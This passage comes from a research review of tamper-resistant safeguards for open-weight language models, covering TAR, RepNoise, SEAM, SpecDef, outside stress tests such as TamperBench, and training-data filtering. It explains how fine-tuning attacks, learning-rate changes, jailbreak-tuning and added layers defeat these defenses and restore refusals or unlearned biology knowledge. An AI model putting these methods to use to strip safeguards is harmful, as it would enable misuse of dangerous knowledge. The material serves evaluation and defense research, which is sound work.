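| Robustness to bounded changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | – |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | – |
| Simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling | – | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries between these templates are loose. KT-IPA combines two of them, and Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote under bounded changes but also discuss it as a simulated attack. More importantly, they argue that every template represents the attacker in a limited way: as a disturbance of a certain size, the activations as they were before release, a short simulated attack, or a relation between gradients that held when training stopped. Nothing maintains these conditions once somebody else controls the weights. They expected the protection to weaken as an attacker kept training,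 and it did to some degree in all 72 of their test runs.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The best-known look-ahead defense is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, by Tamirisa and colleagues. It works in a loop:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this was an unlearning method called random mapping.
2. A program copies the weights and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning, choosing the attack at random from a prepared set.
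3. It measures how well the safeguard held up in the attacked copy.
4. It updates the original weights in the direction that would have made the safeguard hold up better, and adds a correction that preserves general ability. Then it throws the copy away and returns to step 2.

For dangerous knowledge, the loop ran 750 times. If A stands for an attack, the developer is minimizing

λ₁ · (average over attacks A of L_TR(A(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

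L_TR is small when the safeguard has survived in the attacked model. L_retain is the prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations on the same text before the loop began.

Step 4 is the difficult one because an exact update would require tracing how a small change to the original weights would alter each of the 64 steps that followed. TAR instead treats the change made by the attack as fixed. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.5, and the safeguard would have worked better at 1.6. TAR then moves the original weight toward 2.1, as if the next attack would again subtract 0.5. The update is only approximate, because the change made by a real attack would depend on the new starting point, but it takes little enough computation to run on a model with eight billion weights.

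The choice of L_TR made a large difference. MLAC, an earlier method for much smaller language models, tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, training eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps. For refusals, they rewarded the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

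### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, using 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security. The attacks varied in data, length, optimizer and other settings, and many differed from those used in training. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted one. RMU is the standard unlearning method described earlier.

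| | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, RMU after attacks (average) | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Unrelated MMLU, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Unrelated MMLU, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

These average results were far better than any earlier method's, but some individual attacks still succeeded. In biology, most of the 26 attacks left accuracy near 25%, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost the original model's level. By the definition of survival used earlier, the biology safeguard therefore failed within the budget its inventors had tested. In chemistry and computer security, no attack raised accuracy above 38%. TAR was less reliable against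 LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers can patch such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training set, though this only helps against attacks that somebody has thought of.

The safeguard also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The biology version lost 19% of its original score, nearly twice the loss that an attack can cause and still count as successful under Hossain and colleagues' criteria. Che and colleagues' finding that TAR models had difficulty producing fluent text is further evidence of lost ability.

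TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. Its conversation rating had already fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues made different claims about how long TAR lasts in two versions of their paper. In the 2024 version, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps. They tested it with 28 attacks, most 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. In one attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed high until the end, while an older unlearning method failed in under 20 steps. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 uses attacks of 500 steps by default and makes a more modest claim of resistance to hundreds of steps,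 which is the one to cite.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, follows the information-removal template and has three terms:

L = L_c − β · L_h + α · D(Z, noise)

The first term keeps the model good at harmless tasks, and the second makes harmful answers less likely. In the third, Z stands for the activations that harmful text produces, and D measures how far their distribution is from random noise. If every harmful text produced activations drawn from the same noise, the activations would carry no information about which text the model was given, and later layers could not use them to produce a relevant answer. RepNoise applies the third term at every layer.

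According to Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise resists later fine-tuning because it removes harmful information throughout the model. RMU, by contrast, adds noise at only one layer.

RepNoise was tested on a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths. An AI classifier rated how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. Without a defense, the score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it reached only 0.08 to 0.13. Leaving out the noise term gave scores from 0.26 to 0.77, so most of the protection came from that term. Extra refusal training gave no protection.

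The classifier could give a high score to a useless answer. A model with random weights scored above 0.8 after training on the 10,000 examples, just by imitating the style of harmful text. This makes high scores in the experiment hard to interpret, but it doesn't weaken the case for RepNoise, whose scores stayed low. A more serious limit is that RepNoise resisted attacks with new examples only if they came from the same kind of data as the defender's. An attacker chooses the data after release and has no reason to use the same kind.

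### SEAM: making the model destroy itself

The idea of a self-destructing model goes back to the 2023 work on MLAC. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argued that earlier defenses made harmful training harder but still possible, so a stronger attack would succeed. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful training reduce the model's general ability.

Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. One step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights by −η · g_h, which changes the capability loss by approximately

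−η · g_h · g_c = −η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos(g_h, g_c)

Each step of harmful training slightly improves the model's general ability when the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive cosine) and reduces it when they point in opposite directions (a negative cosine). SEAM therefore adds the cosine to its training loss, so that training pushes the cosine down. A second term raises the harmful loss, so that an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps, and a third trains the model to refuse.

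Changing the angle between two gradients requires second derivatives, which say how each gradient changes when the weights do. A model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them. Wang and colleagues avoid computing these by comparing the gradient at two nearby points. For a small ε and a direction v, the effect of moving along v is approximately

[g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

In one test, SEAM was trained on seven categories of harmful request and attacked with examples from the remaining categories. The table shows the results on a Llama 2 model as the attacker's learning rate increases. General ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests.

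| Attack | Harmfulness, no defense | Ability, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.04 | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 0.27 | 51.9% | 0.12 | 49.7% |
| Second | 0.79 | 50.2% | 0.02 | 47.7% |
| Third | 0.79 | 49.1% | 0.00 | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 48.8% | 0.00 | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 0.78 | 48.9% | 0.00 | 26.6% |

Unlike TAR, SEAM barely reduced the model's performance before an attack, and harmless fine-tuning still worked. After training on each task, the protected model classified news articles about as well as the original (89.7% against 90.0%) and did slightly worse on school math (17.3% against 18.8%). When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which is good evidence that the term works as intended.

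Under the paper's criterion, a model is compromised if its harmfulness passes 0.10 while its ability stays above 30%. The weakest attack in the table narrowly met that standard. The model was much less harmful than an unprotected one, but it had barely begun to self-destruct.

Another weakness of self-destruction as a deterrent is that an attacker who ruins a copy of the model loses only one training run and can start again from the original download with different settings. The defense works only if none of the settings they are likely to try produces a model that is both harmful and useful. One obvious variation is to train on ordinary tasks at the same time to try to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood this, but they leave open how it would fare against attacks designed specifically to keep the model capable, and they did not test very large models.

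### How much does slowing an attacker down achieve?

Many anchoring defenses work, at least in part, by making harmful fine-tuning slower. A model with one weight, w, shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the attacker wants to move w to a value w*, and the loss is

L(w) = ½ · a · (w − w*)²

The number a is the curvature, which says how steeply the loss rises on either side of w*. The gradient is a · (w − w*), so a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηa. To remove 99% of the distance, the attacker needs

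k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − ηa)

steps, rounded up.

| Curvature | Learning rate | Distance left after each step | Steps to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 44 |

Making the loss a hundred times flatter makes the attack about a hundred times longer only if the attacker keeps the same learning rate. The attacker can cancel the effect by raising the learning rate a hundredfold, because the progress made in each step depends only on the product ηa. Making the loss steeper fails in the same way. With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step overshoots and the distance grows ninefold, but if the attacker lowers the rate to 0.001, the attack again takes 44 steps. A defense tested at a single learning rate can therefore look much stronger than it is.

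Real models have billions of weights, and the curvature of their loss varies by direction. Basic gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. That rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, or training becomes unstable in the direction where the loss curves most sharply.

Suppose the attacker needs to make progress in a direction with curvature 1, and the developer has added another direction with curvature 10,000. The learning rate must now be below 0.0002. At 0.0001, removing 99% of the distance in the attacker's direction takes 46,050 steps. The best fixed rate would roughly halve that, which is still far more than 44. The protection comes from the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, which the attacker can't change by choosing another learning rate.

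Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this reasoning to narrow down a developer's options. One is to release the model at a point where fine-tuning gets stuck, but such points are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. Another is to move the released weights far from any harmful solution, but a model trained on most of the internet is already close to one. A third is to flatten the loss, but someone fine-tuning the model can compensate by raising the learning rate. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

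Even then, the gain depends on the attacker's method. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a loss with a single smooth valley, the number of steps that guarantees a result within ε of the minimum is about

√(2 · L · d² / ε)

where L is an upper limit on the curvature and d is the distance to the solution. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in L raises this number only tenfold. It is also a guarantee for the worst case, so a particular attack may finish sooner.

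### Locking a model by stretching its weights

A developer can raise the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. For example, suppose a model with two weights computes u · w · x, where u, w and x all equal 1. Multiplying w by 100 and dividing u by 100 leaves the output at 1. But if the loss is half the squared error, its curvature with respect to u is (w · x)², which rises from 1 to 10,000. The same small change to u now has a hundred times the effect on the output.

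Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, does this to the matrices of a full-sized model. Any weight matrix W equals a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ contains the singular values, which give the amounts by which W stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, which turns Σ into a new matrix S, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

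(UΣS⁻¹Uᵀ) · (USVᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W

Rosati and colleagues prove that, under conditions that standard networks roughly meet, stretching a weight matrix in this way raises the largest curvature of the loss. An attacker must then lower the learning rate. If α is large enough, the usable rates are so low that the updates are lost to rounding, and any higher rate wrecks the model.

The edit needs no training and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. On a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion. The researchers then tried to restore biology knowledge the model had unlearned by fine-tuning it. Without SpecDef, its WMDP score rose above 60% after 20 to 120 steps. With α at 10,000 in five layers, every run broke the model, usually within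 ten steps, and the average final score was between 17% and 22%, no better than guessing.

Too small a factor can help the attacker. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers that adapt the step size, and larger gradients can speed up training with these optimizers as long as it stays stable. With α at 1,000, harmful fine-tuning ended after an average of 33 steps instead of 293, and the answers were at least as harmful, although the model broke in at least one of three repeats. Optimizers that correct for curvature helped the attacker somewhat, but they also failed once α was high enough.

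SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an early version as a lock on all training. They compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music that some laws forbid people to break. Such a lock suits a developer who wants a model used only as released, but is a poor fit for one who wants others to build on it. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only some kinds of training.

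### What it costs to break the lock

The same mathematics shows how to get around SpecDef. A matrix that stretches its input by a factor of 1,000,000 can be replaced with three matrices that each stretch it by 100, which are much easier to train. In general, making the network k times as deep reduces a factor of α to its kth root. Rosati and colleagues prove that this workaround applies to any defense that slows training by inflating weight matrices. They also prove that, under common assumptions about how networks are built, no other way of rewriting a model's weights can raise the curvature without limit.

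The attacker's effort grows in proportion to the number of layers added, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of α. When the researchers stretched a single layer of the Llama model, one added layer was enough to defeat a factor of 100,000, and three were enough for a factor of a billion.

Locking every layer makes the lock harder to get around, because moderate stretches multiply as they pass through the network. In a small model with 360 million weights and α at ten million, fine-tuning around the lock took 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. Many gaming graphics cards have that much memory. The researchers lacked the computing power to test a fully locked large model. An attacker who recognizes the inserted layers may not need the extra memory or time, since they could merge each one with its neighbor and recover the original matrix.

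Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money, but can't secure a model against a determined and well-equipped attacker. Of the two tests described earlier, SpecDef might pass the test of ordinary adaptation, but only by preventing such adaptation, and it would fail the test of well-funded removal. Their proof applies to defenses that work by controlling training speed, so it does not rule out a defense that requires the attacker to supply information the model lacks.

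Another approach increases the memory needed for training. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, from Apple, replaces parts of a finished model with deeper networks that imitate them. Fine-tuning has to store intermediate results from each layer to work backward through the model, but running the model does not, so the added depth increases memory use more for an attacker than for an ordinary user. The paper reports that the lock withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

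All of these defenses are meant to stop fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls this an incomplete idea of tamper resistance, because someone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or activations without training it, and with far fewer resources.

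## How have these resistant safeguards fared in outside tests?

The developers of TAR, RepNoise and SEAM chose the attacks for their own tests. Other researchers have since attacked many such defenses, and most gave little protection once the test changed. Casper and colleagues observe that research on defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best resistance found in outside tests is several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because each step can use many examples, and 300 steps of 32 examples each cover 9,600. But the 2024 claim for TAR was that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps, and that did not hold up in outside tests.

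### Small changes to the original tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise using the weights their developers had published. They attacked the models only by fine-tuning, because neither team of developers had claimed protection against anything else.

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples, so two runs with the same settings produce somewhat different models. The original RepNoise test had shuffling turned off. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack.

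They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's 70%. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first test was accurate but included too few runs of each attack.

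If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 30% of the time, a researcher who runs it once will probably report that the defense held. But an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and ten runs raise that chance to 97%.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the inventors' training programs with a widely used one. Attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise protected its model no better than ordinary safety training did. A slight change in how the learning rate varied during training was enough to overcome TAR. TAR had made the gradients in the first few steps of an attack extremely large, which often destabilized training and damaged the model. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

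Tamirisa and colleagues also reported their results in a way that made TAR look stronger. Their 2024 paper gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same fine-tuning run with the same data. Only two used LoRA, and the paper's figures showed that LoRA largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 27.9%, which looks like success even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

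### Signs that the knowledge was still there

Like ordinary unlearning, RepNoise and TAR seem to hide harmful information without removing it, because training on unrelated material brought it back. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions largely recovered.

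Qi and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge from the first published version of TAR's weights without any training. The standard WMDP test checks only which answer letter the model ranks highest at the start of its response, and on that test accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another language model read the full answers, accuracy was above 45%. A second version of the weights fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. More generally, some defenses against fine-tuning also fail against changes that need no training, which is the problem that *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* addresses.

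### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues looked closely at two defenses. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, released in February 2026, to test many models against the same attacks. They tested 21 language models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering: two of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

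For each of the 189 pairings of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, or 7,560 trials in all. It kept the combination that scored highest for harmfulness while staying within the 10% limit on lost ability. This is much closer to what a persistent attacker would do than a single run with fixed settings.

Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to be susceptible to a jailbreak. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, between 0.76 and 0.84.

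A developer's ordinary safety training made no consistent difference. Across the malicious attacks, the finished version of a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. Only part of that difference came from more refusals, and poorer answers also contributed. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models ended up more harmful than their base versions, mostly because they wrote better answers.

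Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with a defense built in. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from the model not following instructions, since it left out the answer letter in 22% of its responses. When another language model graded the answers and gave credit for correct ones without a letter, the score rose only to 0.24. The large loss of capability affects people who download the model for honest purposes as well as attackers who unlock it.

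The size of TAR's measured benefit also depends on which judge grades the answers. Hossain and colleagues regraded them with a smaller StrongREJECT judge trained to reproduce the main judge's scores. Under this judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, substantially below the undefended model's 0.76. For most other models, the two judges supported the same conclusions. It isn't clear which judge is more accurate for a model as damaged as this one, so TAR may have reduced harmfulness more than the worst-case figure suggests, though it still made the model less capable.

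CRL is a defense that trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless material. By contrast, it barely reduced the model's capability but did almost nothing against malicious attacks, after which models with and without CRL both averaged 0.85. After harmless fine-tuning, the average was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

### Defenses rebuilt from their published descriptions

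Developers of defenses often publish defended weights for only one or two models, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with eight billion weights each, using the settings recommended in the original papers. None of the 21 models resisted the full set of attacks while staying useful.

Four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune) left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. T-Vaccine and a data-cleaning method called CTRL damaged capability the most, reducing the Llama models' scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after attack still averaged at least 0.70.

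These last results may make the two methods look worse than they are. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data mixture damaged the model just as badly, which suggests that the data or settings caused the damage. T-Vaccine's inventors measured the model's usefulness only after users had fine-tuned it for their own task, so they may not have intended it to work well before then.

Several of the defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the training data. They also searched for better settings for two of the defenses, Booster and TAR. Against this weak attack, tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen3 model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Tuned TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on a Llama chat model. Tuning also reduced the damage to capability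 in five of six cases.

Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses ended at 0.82 or higher. So with good settings, a defense can be useful against a small amount of harmful data in an otherwise ordinary training set, but it may do almost nothing against someone who trains only on harmful data.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models without special defenses. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA brought a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the version with eight billion. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Jailbreak-tuning brought the larger Qwen3 model to 0.88 and the smaller one to 0.89. Size did not protect these models, but the experiment did not show whether a defense would work better on a large model than on a small one.

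The paper's conclusions about defenses became more pessimistic between versions. The February abstract by Hossain and colleagues called a method named Triplet a leading defense. The full paper, for a conference in August, drops that claim and concludes that current defenses largely fail. TamperBench is also not entirely independent, because two of its authors helped invent CRL. The overlap is little cause for concern here, since they reported that CRL failed.

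### Training for longer

TamperBench varies the attack's settings, whereas Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and tracked its effects over time. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

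All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. That alone would not mean much, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The average increase was 0.372, however, and the largest was 0.520. On a Llama 3.1 model at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version finished at 0.528. After three passes through the data, the defenses had made practically no difference to how harmful this model became. (These figures come from the smaller StrongREJECT judge, so they are not directly comparable with TamperBench's main scores.)

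In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Many of the defenses therefore did not even delay the attack much.

The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Ability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
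| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Attacking Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer released. CTRAP is a self-destruction defense, so harmful training should have ruined the model, but the model lost only 13% of its ability, slightly more than TamperBench's limit and far less than a collapse. VAA came closer to the intended effect on Qwen3, where the attack destroyed nearly half the model's ability.

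VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the general failure. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But even before the attack, the defense had cut Zephyr's ability score by more than a third, from 0.664 to 0.425. A model that weak may score low on harmfulness because its answers are poor. Zloczower and colleagues add that a longer attack might still have succeeded.

Each run used only one random seed, and all runs used the same harmful data. The capability test had just 600 questions, which the researchers had also used to choose settings for four of the defenses. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge rather than preserve refusals. However, the attack was simple and wasn't tailored to any particular defense, so a more skillful attacker would probably have done better.

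### Scoring the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single number that reflects both how long a safeguard lasts and how useful the model remains. At each step t of an attack, they multiply a safety score S(t) by a capability score C(t), then take the area under the resulting curve. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is

R = (1/T) · ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

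where T is the length of the attack. S is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied at every step, a model cannot earn a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models both start with S · C = 0.5 and drop to 0.1 when the safeguard fails. If one fails after 400 of 500 steps and the other after 50, their scores are 0.42 and 0.14, although a test run only at the end of the attack would rate them equal. An attacker who runs all 500 steps gets the same result from either model. A safeguard can therefore score high by failing late, even though it did not survive the attack.

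Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, each with four attacks of 500 steps. The model with TAR came last at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Its safety score was very high at 0.917, which corresponds to 8% correct answers. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give readable answers. A version of Llama 3 defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that 0.005 gap is too small to be meaningful. Halving the number of examples in each training step moved one model's score by 0.022.

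### What a sound test requires

The quantity a developer wants to know is the worst outcome that an attacker can achieve for a given budget b:

W(b) = the highest H(A(θ₁)) over all attacks A that cost at most b and keep C(A(θ₁)) ≥ (1 − ε) · C(θ₁)

Any attack possible with a smaller budget is also possible with a larger one, so W(b) never falls as b increases. A test tries only some of the possible attacks, so it gives a lower limit on W(b), and the true value may be much higher.

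A test needs varied attacks, including both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with different data, several learning rates and repeated runs. Some attacks should target the particular defense. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by working out how TAR disrupted training, which they could not have learned from a standard list of attacks. Evaluators should report the worst-case result, optionally alongside an average.

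Testers should also increase the attack budget until the result stops changing. Zloczower and colleagues use a check from research on image classifiers, in which testers double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the first test was too short. A success rate that stays flat is better evidence of resistance, though it may still rise with a longer attack.

Evaluators need to measure a model's capability before the attack as well as after it. The condition in the formula compares the attacked model with the defended one, so a defended model can pass even if the defense had already severely reduced its capability. To meet TamperBench's limit, TAR's released model needed to score only about 0.16 on MMLU-Pro after the attack, while an undefended Llama 3 model needed about 0.40.

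An undefended model should go through the same attacks for comparison, because a low harmfulness score might otherwise only mean that the attack was weak. The developer can then see how much lower the defended model's curve is at each budget, and how much larger a budget an attacker needs to bring it up to the threshold φ. On Llama 3.1, this comparison showed that six defenses achieved almost nothing.

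Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible change to a model would take far too many resources. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure an attack in steps, examples, computing power or human effort. A claim about a defense can still be precise if it specifies the changes tested. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

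### Defenses and models that remain untested

Between them, Qi, Hossain, Zloczower and their colleagues tested nine of the fifteen defenses in Zloczower and colleagues' survey. They did not test LoX, AntiDote, Antibody, KT-IPA, MLAC or SEAM. SEAM would be worth testing too, because its published results were among the most impressive. The results for the nine tested defenses give reason to doubt the published figures, but they do not prove that SEAM would fail.

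TamperBench and the 72-run experiment both measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about safeguards meant to keep certain knowledge out of a model. The work on TAR's biology safeguard does concern knowledge, but only for one method on one small model. Nearly all the defended models in these studies had eight billion weights or fewer, and the tests focused on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet done adversarial studies of other changes, such as merging and compression, alongside tamper-resistant training.

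### How much is delay worth?

A defense that eventually fails may still be useful if it makes an attack expensive. Qi and colleagues accept this and say TAR and RepNoise may raise costs for some adversaries. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study of fairly small models probably cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, a defense that holds for 500 steps adds about $10 to the cost of an attack.

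Failed attempts also add to the cost. If each run costs $10 and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends an average of $10/p to succeed, or about $33 when p is 30%. To push the average above $1,000, the upper limit for cheap removal, a defense would have to make more than 99% of runs fail. TamperBench's 40-run search, which would cost $400 at the same rate, found a successful attack on every model.

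Only one person has to do this work, since anyone who unlocks a model can upload the result. The delay therefore protects the public only until the most capable and motivated attacker finishes.

Costs would be higher for larger models. If the price of a step grows in proportion to the number of weights, 10,000 steps on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $20,000. That would deter many individuals, but not the group with a budget in the millions that Wallace and colleagues had in mind for gpt-oss. The number of steps a defense withstands might also rise or fall with model size. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance scales.

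Partial resistance is most useful when safeguards might be weakened by accident, because a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will not run 40 trials to find the settings that best remove its refusals. Booster's result against a little harmful data is encouraging for such cases. CRL's lower score after harmless fine-tuning is also encouraging, although a model that scores 0.26 rather than 0.35 still gives a good deal of harmful help.

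## Does it work better to keep dangerous material out of the model from the start?

For technical knowledge, keeping dangerous material out from the start works better than removing it later. A language model that has never read about a subject is harder to turn into an expert on it than one that learned the subject and then went through unlearning. But the advantage depends on how hard the missing material is to find, and it disappears when someone puts the information in the prompt. It also doesn't extend to general habits, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests.

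The technique is called data filtering: the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it.

### A filter for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then about 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more specialized text. The models differed mainly in how much text on dangerous biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

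The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from research papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about dangerous biology. Running both stages added 0.83% to the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those used later in training, many of them harmless.

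O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented the four options to the model separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
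|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the later text | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the models couldn't compare options, filtering brought them down to about the level of guessing, at almost no cost to their general ability.

### Resistance to 10,000 steps

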